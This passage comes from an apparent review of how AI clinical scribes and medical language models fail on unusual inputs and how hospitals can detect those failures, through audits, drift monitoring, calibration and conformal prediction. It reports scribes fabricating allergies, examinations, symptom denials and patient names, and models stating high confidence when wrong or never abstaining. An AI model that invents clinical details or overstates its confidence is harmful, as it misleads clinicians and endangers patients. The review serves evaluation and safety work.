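| Translating the doctor | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 12 |

More than half of the errors (11 of 20) reached the notes. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, but the difference between the two rows is too large to attribute to chance. When the interpreter mistranslated the doctor, the scribe had usually already recorded the correct English. Omissions reached the notes most often (six of nine for vendor A and seven for vendor B), while only one of the four additions did.

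One omission shows how an interpreter's error can lead to a false statement in the note. The doctor asked in English whether the patient had noticed black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, or bright red blood. The interpreter asked in Spanish only about bright red blood, and the patient answered no. Both scribes wrote that the patient had neither black stools nor bright red blood. The software probably matched the answer to the doctor's question instead of the interpreter's shorter one, though the team had only the finished notes and could not check the transcripts. A doctor who doesn't understand Spanish would have no reason to correct this draft, because it matches what she remembers asking.

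She would probably have written the same thing without a scribe. The study therefore measures how often scribes pass on an interpreter's errors, but can't show whether notes would be better without scribes. A scribe that processes both languages could do better than a doctor who speaks only English. Vendor A's scribe did so twice, recording a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash, both of which the patient's side had mentioned in Spanish and the interpreter had left out. Vendor B's scribe missed both.

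An interpreter's error can also do harm when it stays out of the note. In another scenario, the doctor advised two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes gave six hours, so the team counted this error as not passed on. But a real patient would have gone home with the wrong instruction. At 500 mg a tablet, two tablets every four hours is 6 g of paracetamol a day, above the usual adult limit of 4 g. Anyone who later checked the note would think the patient had received the right advice. Asking the patient to repeat the instructions back through the interpreter would be a better check than reading the note.

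The totals also depend on how the team classified a few odd cases. One patient said in Spanish that he didn't hear well, and the interpreter left this out. Vendor A's scribe then wrote that he had ringing in one ear "with no other hearing problems", which nobody had said. Rabotin and colleagues counted this case and the one about black stools as interpreter errors that reached the note. If they had counted such cases as fabrications by the scribe, the totals would have been 9 and 11.

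### Accents and speech impairments

Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested one scribe on different voices. They used corrected transcripts of five acted consultations to record the same words in different accents, mostly with synthetic voices. Sometimes the patient had the accent and sometimes the doctor did.

The number of errors in the finished notes did not differ significantly by the patient's accent (p = 0.851) or the doctor's (p = 0.98). These p-values mean that if accent had no effect, differences at least this large would still occur by chance about 85% and 98% of the time. Most of the errors were omissions, which were slightly more common for doctors with Chinese and Indian accents (a median of three per note).

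The team tested the scribe on speech impairments using public recordings of people with five kinds of speech disorder. The recordings were not medical conversations, so there was no note to assess, and the team instead measured the share of words that the scribe transcribed correctly. Accuracy was nearly perfect for speakers with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder. It was markedly lower (p < 0.001) for those with a phonological impairment, who regularly replace or drop certain sounds, for example by saying "tup" for "cup".

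*Accents Still Confuse AI*, by contrast, found that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and WhisperX, which builds on it, both made significantly more errors on clinical texts when the speaker was not a native English speaker. Correcting the transcripts with GPT-4o restored the lost accuracy.

These results are compatible because the two studies measured different steps. The Whisper study counted errors in the transcript, while Draper and colleagues counted errors in the finished note, after a language model had processed the transcript. GPT-4o's success at correcting the Whisper transcripts suggests how a scribe's own language model might keep many recognition errors out of the note. If the recogniser produces "high blood pleasure", the model can easily infer "pressure" from context. Context helps less when the recogniser confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" in a dose that could be either.

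The accent study was also too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose an accent raises the average number of errors from 2 per note to 2.5. If errors occur at random, researchers would need about 140 notes for each accent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Draper and colleagues had five consultations for each accent in each role. A transcript contains hundreds of words that can be right or wrong, so a study of transcripts can detect a small difference with far fewer recordings.

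The recordings may also explain part of the disagreement. Synthetic voices speak clearly and at an even pace, and these read out other people's conversations. A patient speaking a second language may hesitate, use an unexpected word or switch languages halfway through a sentence, and a synthetic accent includes none of this. The studies also tested different software.

So a clear accent recorded with a good microphone probably does little harm to the notes of the scribe that Draper and colleagues tested. The result for phonological impairment is harder to apply, because nobody converted those transcripts into notes. But a language model needs mostly correct words around an error to work out what the speaker meant, so it is less likely to correct a transcript with errors throughout. Draper and colleagues recommend that clinics test a scribe locally on their patients' accents and impairments.

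### Noise and background voices

A transcript with only a few extra errors can also lead to a much worse note. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added noise to recordings of 272 acted consultations and compared the notes from each conversation with and without it. They built their own scribe from Whisper and a large Qwen3 model. GPT-5.2 checked each note against a list of facts that physicians had checked, and rated the note unsafe if at least one major error could plausibly increase the risk to the patient.

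| Recording | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 14% |
| Steady noise, quietest level | 27% |
| Steady noise, loudest level | 40% |
| Other people's speech, quietest level | 67% |
| Other people's speech, loudest level | 92% |

The steady noise came from offices, cafeterias and traffic. At its quietest level, it raised the word error rate from 16.5 to 17.3. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words spoken. The noise added only about seven errors per 1,000 words, but the share of unsafe notes doubled. In one recording, a patient said that he didn't see a larger circular rash, and the transcript left out "didn't". In others, "flights of stairs" became "steps" and "two hours" became "two days". A vendor's figure for transcription accuracy counts each of these word errors the same as an error in an "um".

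Other people's speech did more harm because the recogniser transcribed it along with the patient's. The output for a man with an aching ankle included a question about blood in his stool and a prescription for metformin. A commercial scribe may be better at filtering out other voices than this experimental one. But an open bay in an emergency department, where the next patient is a few feet away, is a different setting from a closed consulting room.

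At the loudest noise levels, the team also tested a safeguard that required the language model to support each safety-related entry with an exact quotation from the transcript. The software deleted entries that had none. Unsafe notes fell from 40% to 33% with steady noise and from 92% to 71% with other speech. The safeguard removes entries the language model made up, but not mistakes already in the transcript, such as the missing "didn't".

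A study for the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for former soldiers, had similar results. Federal Practitioner reported that 11 scribes produced notes from five acted consultations, of which two included accents, one had background noise and one involved masks. People wrote notes from the same recordings, according to NEJM Clinician. Raters who didn't know who had written each note preferred the human notes in every case, and the gaps were especially wide with noise and masks. The widest gap was for the noisy consultation, about back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes' notes averaged 20.3, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. Because only one consultation was noisy, it's unclear how much of that gap was due to the noise rather than other difficulties in the consultation.

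### How often scribes make errors in ordinary consultations

To judge how many errors unusual speech adds, researchers need to know how often scribes go wrong on ordinary speech, since an error in the note of a patient with an accent might have happened anyway. The most detailed count so far is in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The team ran 142 consultations in English through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and got 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were British general practice appointments with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 were simulated visits to US clinics, and the team wrote the other 40.

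Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for a particular kind of error on each of the first 11 passes and for any other errors on the last. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each checked these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings, some of which describe the same error. The team estimates that there were about 265 distinct errors.

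At least one of these errors appeared in 177 notes (31.3%, with a margin of error from 27.0% to 35.6%). The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One note recorded half the actual dose of paracetamol, and another listed nifedipine, a drug for high blood pressure, instead of the patient's ibuprofen. The scribes had no access to patient records, and such access might have prevented them from inventing names, sexes and dates. Excluding those inventions, 24.8% of notes contained an error.

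The share of notes with an error depends heavily on how strict the checker is about what counts as one. The team had Claude Opus 5 check the proposed errors in 115 of the notes again, this time keeping any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note was filed. This share rose from 28% to 97%. GPT-5.5 working alone under the original strict instructions gave 55%.

Clinicians also checked a sample. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 rejected errors that the team had mixed into the sample. Either the strict instructions excluded real errors or clinicians tend to accept any error pointed out to them, and Fox and colleagues can't tell which. The team works for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI but used none of them in the study.

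The 31% figure is probably too low a baseline for comparison with the speech studies. One of the three scribes, which supplied half of the notes, received written transcripts instead of audio, so it did not need speech recognition. Errors appeared in 21% of its notes, compared with 117 of 283 (41%) for the two scribes that received audio. The products differ in other ways, so speech recognition may not explain the gap.

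These figures can't be compared directly with the results for interpreters or accents, because each team counted errors differently. A clinic that finds serious errors in half of its interpreted consultations can't blame the interpreting until it has checked its ordinary consultations by the same method. It would find some of the same kinds of error there. The census found 20 cases in which a scribe recorded advice that nobody gave or a patient's denial of symptoms that nobody had asked about. The false denial of black stools was an error of this kind, and such errors evidently also occur without an interpreter.

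The census also shows that scribes can invent details when they fail to make out speech. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. In a real emergency, that could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. When another patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes marked something as unclear instead. A patient with a severe speech impairment would give a scribe many more gaps to fill, so staff should check such a patient's note against what they remember, even if the note looks complete.

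### What acted consultations leave out

Most of these recordings come from quiet rooms. When researchers have added noise, results have usually worsened, and *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (BMJ Future Health, 2025) also reports a notable increase in errors, especially omissions. However, people in a noisy room speak up, move closer and repeat themselves, which adding noise to a finished recording doesn't reproduce, so the experiment by Jiang, Guo and colleagues may overstate the effect of noise.

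Actors are also easier to follow than people who are ill or upset. Draper and colleagues had actors play patients with five personality types and found no significant difference in errors between the types. The median ranged from 1.5 errors for conscientious patients to 3.5 for extraverted ones, but each type appeared in only four consultations. An actor playing an anxious patient still has to get across the facts in the brief. Someone who is crying or struggling for breath may stop mid-sentence or answer with a nod, which a microphone can't pick up.

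These studies include little speech from children. In the interpreter study's scenarios about sick children, a caregiver answered for the child. Children's speech differs from adults' in pitch and pronunciation, and at a child's appointment, a parent and a doctor often talk over the child and each other.

Families interrupt each other more than actors with a script, who mostly take turns. Clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reported that scribes attributed words to the wrong person when relatives or interpreters were present. General practitioners in *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that summaries were worse when several people took part or patients switched languages.

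Hurried clinicians also speak differently from actors. They look at a rash without describing it, and they change their minds aloud. One doctor in the census proposed a thumb splint, then immediately said he would brace the arm instead. Two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied. A busy clinician may also have only a minute to check the draft before the next patient. All of these studies assessed drafts that no clinician had corrected, so their error rates don't measure how many errors remain in signed notes.

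## Observation of tools in use

Researchers who test an AI scribe on acted consultations can compare each note with a transcript. A hospital that uses the scribe every day usually has only the signed note, which the clinician may already have corrected. Errors can still be discovered in four main ways.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit, in which clinicians check a sample of outputs | The error rate in that sample | Rare errors, and anything said in the room that the record lacks |
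| Complaints and staff reports | That a kind of error happens, and sometimes what harm it did | Errors that nobody noticed or reported |
| Pilot, in which a small group tries the tool | Which tasks the users find it good or bad at | Errors the users overlooked |
| Automatic monitoring by software | Changes across all inputs or outputs | Errors the software can't recognise |

All four tend to undercount errors, because most notes have no verified correct version to check against and clinicians fix many errors without telling anyone. Suppose a clinic's scribe drafts 1,000 notes and 310 contain an error, about the rate in the census of three scribes. Clinicians correct 250 of these and report five of those corrections. Of the 60 patients whose signed notes are still wrong, 12 read them, six spot the error and two complain. The clinic has heard about seven errors out of 310. If it hears about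 14 the next year, the scribe may have got worse, or people may have become more willing to report. Pooling reports from several tools, as in capability-based monitoring, can't reveal errors that nobody reported.

Staff may correct many errors without reporting them. In the pilot described in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, GPT-4o summarised records that the surgeons had only as PDFs. The summaries had errors that needed correcting in 40% of cases and were not thorough enough in 45%. In ordinary use, staff would have reported few of those errors.

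A low number of edits may mean that the drafts are good or that staff are checking them less carefully. NYU Langone tried a tool on 100 admissions to draft hospital-course summaries. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI drafts than of summaries written by physicians, yet senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts.

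Voluntary reports also tend to become less frequent over time. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that 28 physicians tried for a month and 1,028 people then used over five months. Users gave less feedback after the pilot, which Yuksel attributes to routine use. The reports that do arrive rarely include the total number of uses, so readers usually can't tell how often an error occurs. Doctors at a webinar run by the Australian medical defence organisation Avant called AI scribe errors "frequent", according to AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’*, and one described a scribe recording a neurological examination that never took place.

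Audits come closest to giving a failure rate, though some don't examine real use. Ars Technica (2026), in *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up*, reports that Ontario's auditor general criticised the province's recommended scribes after reviewing tests on two simulated consultations. Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI (2026), has graded a tool in daily use that drafts a discharge note on patients' social needs. Between November 2025 and May 2026, clinicians' scores for its quality averaged above 4.75 out of 5 in every category. This is encouraging for a tool with one narrow task, but if the lowest possible score is 1, an average of 4.75 could mean that one note in 16 got a 1 and the rest got a 5.

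### Errors that NHS patients found

Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began looking into AI scribes after patients told its local branches that scribes were putting errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to answer a short survey. The poll asked for opinions, so the evidence about errors comes from the accounts.

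*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several patients who noticed errors that staff had missed. One, who works in healthcare, received a summary with a wrong diagnosis and was told it was a typo when she queried it. The scan had found "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis, but the AI scribe had dropped the "null". Stanciuc also lists a drug swapped for another with a similar name and a missing instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine.

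Another item on that list is a scribe's statement that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac. This appears to be a case described in BJGP Life by the GP who spotted the error. The list therefore mixes errors that patients caught with at least one that a doctor caught, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often either group catches errors.

A single case can show where checking failed. Fortune (2025) traced a false diabetes diagnosis to an AI summary at an NHS practice. A clinician should have reviewed the summary before it entered the patient's record, but the error got through, and no one noticed it until a nurse asked the patient about the diabetes.

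Complaints probably miss many errors because patients often don't know that a scribe is in use. Of the 2,795 people in the poll with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were unaware of any scribe. Many of their clinicians may not have used one, but a patient who wasn't told about a scribe will naturally blame the doctor for a mistake in the notes.

However, people with a bad experience are more likely to send in an account, and one person told Healthwatch England that a clinic letter had become more accurate. NHS records also had errors before scribes arrived. In an earlier Healthwatch survey, a quarter of adults had found mistakes in theirs (Pharmacy Business, *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*). Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer errors than clinicians do, and 44 volunteered accounts can't show which is true.

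They also can't establish that any of the inputs were out of scope. One patient with a communication disability found that the AI notes didn't match what they had meant to say. Unusual speech may have been the cause, but the account doesn't identify the scribe or the voices its maker had tested it on. Finding out would be difficult in England, where Stanciuc counts 27 scribes in use and the regulator has not classed them as medical devices. NHS England published a list of 19 suppliers in January 2026, but the suppliers had certified themselves, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026).

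### A summary tool at Mount Sinai

A team at Mount Sinai evaluated Epic IP Insights, a generative tool built into Epic's record system, across seven hospitals. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The team used software to check nearly every summary in its sample, whereas complaints start from errors that someone happened to notice.

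The team's error detector flags statements it classifies as fabrications. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgements on five more, and ran it on the other 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven in a typical summary of 60 statements.

Yesil Science treats every flagged statement as an invention, but the detector makes mistakes. Its labels matched the physicians' on 96.95% of 295 statements and differed on nine. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate of invented statements would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, and nearer 15% if all nine were fabrications that the detector missed. The error could be larger in either direction because five summaries are too few to represent the variety in seven hospitals. Physicians could narrow the range with little effort by checking a few dozen more summaries.

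The tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Hospital notes repeat each other so much that the unused 94% contain far less than 94% of the information, so Yesil Science may be too harsh in calling this cherry-picking. But the summary will omit anything recorded only in an unused note, and the detector can't find omissions.

The researchers also had the tool write summaries again and compared 385 pairs. The two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs. The inconsistency may be less serious than this figure suggests, because two summaries of 60 statements can differ in one trivial detail. The comparison is useful to a hospital because it doesn't require a correct answer to check against, although two matching summaries can share the same mistake.

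In a survey of clinicians, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. The second figure seems high for a tool with around seven flagged statements per summary, though Yesil Science presents it as a sign of distrust.

The evaluation doesn't show that the records fell outside what the tool was validated for, so these may be the errors it makes on the kind of records it was built for.

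### A scribe at children's appointments

Pilot studies can give a better idea of which inputs cause trouble, because the same people use a tool for several kinds of work. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Primary Care* (2025), 39 clinicians in a large US network of children's practices had an AI scribe for 12 weeks. They used it at 32% of eligible visits (6,249 of 19,264).

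The clinicians found the scribe most helpful for urgent visits and for summarising the history of the current illness. It was worse at summarising and organising preventive and behavioural visits. One likely reason is that an urgent visit usually concerns one recent problem, such as an earache, so the history is short and has a clear order. A preventive visit may cover feeding, sleep, growth, school and vaccines within 20 minutes, and the clinician has to file each under its own heading.

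If the vendor had tested the scribe mainly on adults with a new complaint, both the patients and the note format at these visits would have been out of scope. The clinicians' ratings don't show what the vendor tested. The good results at urgent visits suggest that the children's age alone was not the problem.

Users' impressions can also be unreliable. Eighteen of the 39 clinicians said the scribe helped them finish work sooner, but the record system's logs showed no significant change in the time they spent on documentation. Their impressions of accuracy could be wrong too, and the pilot didn't check the notes against recordings. *Clinician Perceptions of Ambient AI Scribing During a Pilot Study* (Baker, Bin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month pilot in a children's emergency department that had similar limits. Clinicians' documentation became more manageable and nothing the team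 measured got worse, but clinicians can't report errors they never saw.

### Therapists' shorthand

The mismatch between tests and use is much clearer in a pilot at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. The centre wanted software to turn the scratch notes therapists make during a session into SOAP notes. Its technical team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on thousands of the centre's old SOAP notes, paired with synthetic scratch notes because therapists don't normally keep the real ones.

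In *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025) interviewed ten occupational therapists before and after a trial in which the therapists used Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks and then a custom model for three weeks. They also interviewed ten colleagues who had not taken part.

Real scratch notes varied widely. Some therapists wrote full sentences, some used shorthand or symbols, and some relied on memory. Therapists in schools, who were often watching a whole class, tended to write the least.

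The drafts had several of the failure modes described earlier. One therapist's notes were mostly updates from the family, which belong under "subjective", but the software left that heading empty and put the updates in the plan. Another therapist said that "anxious" became "has anxiety", which turns a description into a diagnosis. A third found that drafts presented the family's reports as the therapist's own observations. Both models also left out that therapist's recommendations.

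The custom model received notes in a format it wasn't prepared for, because its developers had used synthetic notes and the therapists gave it real ones. Copilot had no such training and also left out the recommendations, so the synthetic notes can't explain all the errors. The interviews don't show which model did better, because nobody counted the errors and every therapist used Copilot first.

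Many therapists responded by writing fuller notes just for the software, sometimes almost in SOAP format already, which used up the time the tool was meant to save. One therapist stopped using it for an estimated 50% to 75% of notes. Both habits would mislead a manager who looked only at the software's logs, because the inputs would look tidy and the hardest notes would be missing.

### Monitoring the inputs

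No hospital has enough clinicians to check every output, but software can examine every input and raise an alarm when the mix of inputs changes. The hospital first needs a reference set, a collection of inputs on which somebody has found that the tool works adequately. The software represents the reference set and the recent inputs as numbers and calculates the distance between them.

Suppose a tool summarises records that contain typed ward notes, clinic letters and scanned documents. A simple distance uses the share of each type in the reference set (p) and in the latest month (q):

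distance = ½ Σ |p − q|

If the shares were 80%, 15% and 5% in the reference set and are now 60%, 15% and 25%, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20. To find out whether that is large, the hospital draws random samples of 500 documents from the reference set and measures each sample's distance from the whole set. Chance produces a distance of about 0.02, so the change is about ten times the normal variation. Clinicians should then audit some summaries, mostly of records with scans, because a random sample would include many records that the change hadn't affected.

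This method detects changes only in things the hospital thought to count. A more general method compares the embeddings of new and earlier inputs. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a model calculates so that similar inputs get similar lists. The distance between embeddings can reveal an unfamiliar template or writing style, but staff can't tell from the distance what has changed.

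It also doesn't tell them whether the tool is doing worse. Guan and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model that compares a small image of tissue with written descriptions of tumour and normal tissue and picks the better match. The images came from a public, labelled set covering five hospitals. Three hospitals that shared a type of scanner supplied the reference set, and the other two each used a different scanner.

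The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new hospital and used several measures to calculate each batch's distance from the reference set. They divided each result by the average distance for batches drawn from the reference set. One of the measures, Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to differences in features that vary little among the reference images.

| Measure | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
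|---|---|---|
| Two other distances (MMD and Wasserstein) | About 25 times normal | About 25 times normal |
| Mahalanobis distance | About 130 times normal | About 270 times normal |
| Change in AUROC | Down by about 0.25 | Up by 0.03 to 0.06 |

Every measure would have raised an alarm at both hospitals, but the model's performance fell at only one. Images from the hospital where the model did slightly better had shifted about twice as far by Mahalanobis distance. These distances respond to any change in the images, such as a different tint from a new scanner, even if the change doesn't make tumours harder to recognise.

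Guan and Zhou then looked at the model's predictions. Their main index is twice the average distance of the predicted tumour probability from 0.5, so it is 0 if every prediction is fifty-fifty and 1 if the model is always certain. The index fell by about 0.05 at the fourth hospital and rose by about 0.1 at the fifth, in line with performance. It is a promising second check because it can also be calculated without knowing the correct answers. But the 20 batches from each hospital share the same scanner, so the study compares only two cases. The index would also stay high if a model became confidently wrong.

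An alarm about inputs is a reason to check the tool's outputs promptly, but it doesn't prove that the tool is failing. The check may reveal a problem serious enough to stop using the tool, as one hospital did with a sepsis alert in 2020. If the check shows that the new inputs cause no trouble, the hospital can add them to the reference set so that the same change doesn't set off the alarm every month.

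Some failures won't trigger an alarm. Concept shift, such as a new threshold for high blood pressure, can leave the notes looking the same. Therapists who tidy their notes for the software make the inputs look normal. The monitor may also miss a scanned page that the tool skips, if both receive only the same text. To catch these failures, a hospital also needs to audit a small random sample of outputs in months when the monitor finds nothing.

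## Tests of whether the model signals that an input is beyond it

Monitoring can show a hospital that this month's notes differ from last year's, but a nurse or doctor needs to know whether to trust the model's output for the note in front of them. The most convenient warning would come from the model itself, which could state low confidence, give several possible answers, or decline to answer (abstention).

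Researchers have tested all three, mostly on multiple-choice exam questions. None of the four main studies below used real patients' notes.

### Expected calibration error

A well-calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies. Suppose a model labels 200 notes. On 100 of them it states 90% confidence and is right 60 times, and on the other 100 it states 70% and is right 65 times. Its confidence is 30 points too high in the first group and 5 points too high in the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

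ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here b is a group of answers with similar confidence, n_b is the number of answers in that group, and n is the total number of answers. For the 200 notes, the result is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.175.

Out-of-scope input can raise a model's expected calibration error (ECE) without changing anything the user sees. A model that outputs 90% confidence on adults' notes and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0. If its accuracy falls to 60% on children's notes and it still outputs 90% confidence, its ECE on those notes is 0.30.

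A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help find errors. For example, a model that is right on 70% of notes and states 70% confidence on every one has an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't show which 30% are wrong. To help find errors, confidence needs to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. AUROC can measure this if it compares right answers with wrong ones instead of true cases with non-cases, and 0.5 again means chance.

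### Confidence when the right answer is missing

In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues had five models each answer 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and state their confidence. The team then replaced the right option in every question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again. Only that option now counted as correct, so accuracy in the second round equals the abstention rate.

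The last column gives the share of questions in the second round that a model got wrong with a confidence above 80%.

| Model | Accuracy: first → second round | Average confidence: first → second round | Confident errors, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% → 19% | 81% → 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% → 38% | 91% → 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% → 37% | 90% → 87% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% → 16% | 91% → 97% | 83% |
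| Mistral 7B | 50% → 24% | 99% → nearly 100% | 76% |

Accuracy fell by 26 to 64 points. Confidence fell by 12 points for GPT-5 and 3 to 5 points for the other two proprietary models, but rose for the two open models.

GPT-5 abstained only half as often as GPT-4o but would have given users more warning, because it reported lower confidence in many of its wrong answers. A user who treated either an abstention or a confidence below 80% as a warning would have been warned on 81% of questions with GPT-5, 57% with GPT-4o and 17% with Llama. A hospital that compared the models only by how often they abstained would wrongly prefer GPT-4o to GPT-5.

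The open models did much worse than the proprietary ones, but probably not because they are open. Both are small models from 2024, and the team ran them in compressed form. Llama's stated confidence also bore little relation to its internal probabilities. When a model chooses between options, software can often read the probability it assigns to each. Llama assigned an average of 28% to the option it chose, close to the 25% of a blind guess, while stating 97%. GPT-4o assigned 88% and stated 86%, so reading its probabilities would not have helped.

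This test removed only the correct answer option and kept all the clinical details, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues present it as a test of missing clinical information. A doctor who recognised the disease but couldn't find it in the list might well hesitate to choose "insufficient information". A "none of the above" option might have produced more abstentions.

The team also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy and confidence barely changed. The team counts this as a failure, though the questions weren't missing any details and GPT-5's confidence already matched its accuracy. The result still suggests that asking for caution in a prompt is a weak safeguard. With the strongest warning, Mistral was right half the time but stated an average confidence of 97%.

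### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The aim is for the set to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The method needs a model that assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a calibration set of cases whose right answers somebody already knows. With 99 calibration cases, it works as follows:

1. For each case, subtract the probability that the model assigned to the right answer from 1. This is the case's score. It is 0.05 if the model assigned 95% to the right answer, and 0.80 if it assigned 20%.
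2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new case, calculate the score that each possible answer would have if it were right, and keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. When the model assigns 55% to heart failure, 30% to pneumonia, 10% to a lung clot and 5% to asthma, the set contains heart failure and pneumonia. When it assigns 97% to heart failure, the set contains only heart failure, and the smaller set indicates less uncertainty.

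If the new case resembles the calibration cases, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when sorted with the 99 calibration scores. At 90 of those ranks, it is at or below the threshold, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its sets are larger.

If the new case is of a different kind, its score is no longer equally likely to fall at each rank. If such cases are harder for the model, the score will more often be among the highest, and the set will leave out the right answer more than 10% of the time.

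The guarantee is also only an average. Suppose that 95% of the calibration notes are adults' and 5% are children's, and that the sets contain the right answer for 92% of adults and 52% of children:

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

On a ward where 70% of the notes are children's, the figure is much lower:

0.30 × 92% + 0.70 × 52% = 64%

The software would still label its sets as 90% reliable. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows a similar failure, in which changing only how often each diagnosis appeared among the test images broke the guarantee. The paper's remedy is to collect new calibration cases in each setting.

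*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease, which were not language models. For each patient, a model gave a set of possible answers, and the sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 97% of patients in the original dataset but only 22% to 25% of those in another. For two of the models, nearly every set in the second dataset contained just one answer. A clinician would have taken a single answer as a sign of certainty, but it was wrong about three times in four.

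The paper presents this collapse as a useful, clear sign that a model is outside its valid range. But measuring the collapse requires knowing the correct answers, so it can't warn someone reading a single output. Measuring how different the inputs look is no substitute. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which used supply-chain data, standard measures detected a shift in all eight tasks but barely correlated with how badly the guarantee failed. The pathology study described earlier found a similarly weak link between measured shift and model performance.

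The guarantee can fail even when the notes stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight language models with 12 combinations of settings, including the degree of compression and the randomness of the output. A test with one combination could substantially overstate how often the sets would contain the right answer with another. A vendor that compresses a model to save money therefore needs to repeat the calibration.

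### Missing details and an option to abstain

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of conformal sets to test whether models become less certain when a question lacks an important detail. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, contains about 2,000 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, each in four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most important detail, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose which detail to remove.

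Machcha and colleagues tested about 20 models, most of them small. For the typical model, adding an option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than removing the detail did. The team concludes that giving models this option matters more for safety than the missing information does.

Part of this difference arises because a question with an extra option allows a larger set even if the model is no less certain. The strongest models also don't fit the pattern well. The table gives the average number of answers in a set for one of the two question collections, using the scoring method described above.

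| Model | Original | Option to abstain added | Detail removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| MedGemma 4B | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

GPT-4.1's sets grew much more when the detail was missing than when the model could abstain. That was appropriate, since its accuracy fell from 82% to 69%. But under the study's second scoring method, removing the detail made almost no difference to GPT-4.1.

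Larger sets did not necessarily lead to abstention. The four GPT models never abstained in any version of the test. A rate of exactly zero for all four is odd, and the way the team extracted the answers may have contributed. The prompt also discouraged abstention by telling the models that one option was correct and that they should make their best effort to select it.

Human reviewers looked at 49 questions that Qwen models had been given with a detail removed. The reviewers judged that a clinician would have declined to answer or asked for more information on 38 of them. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11.

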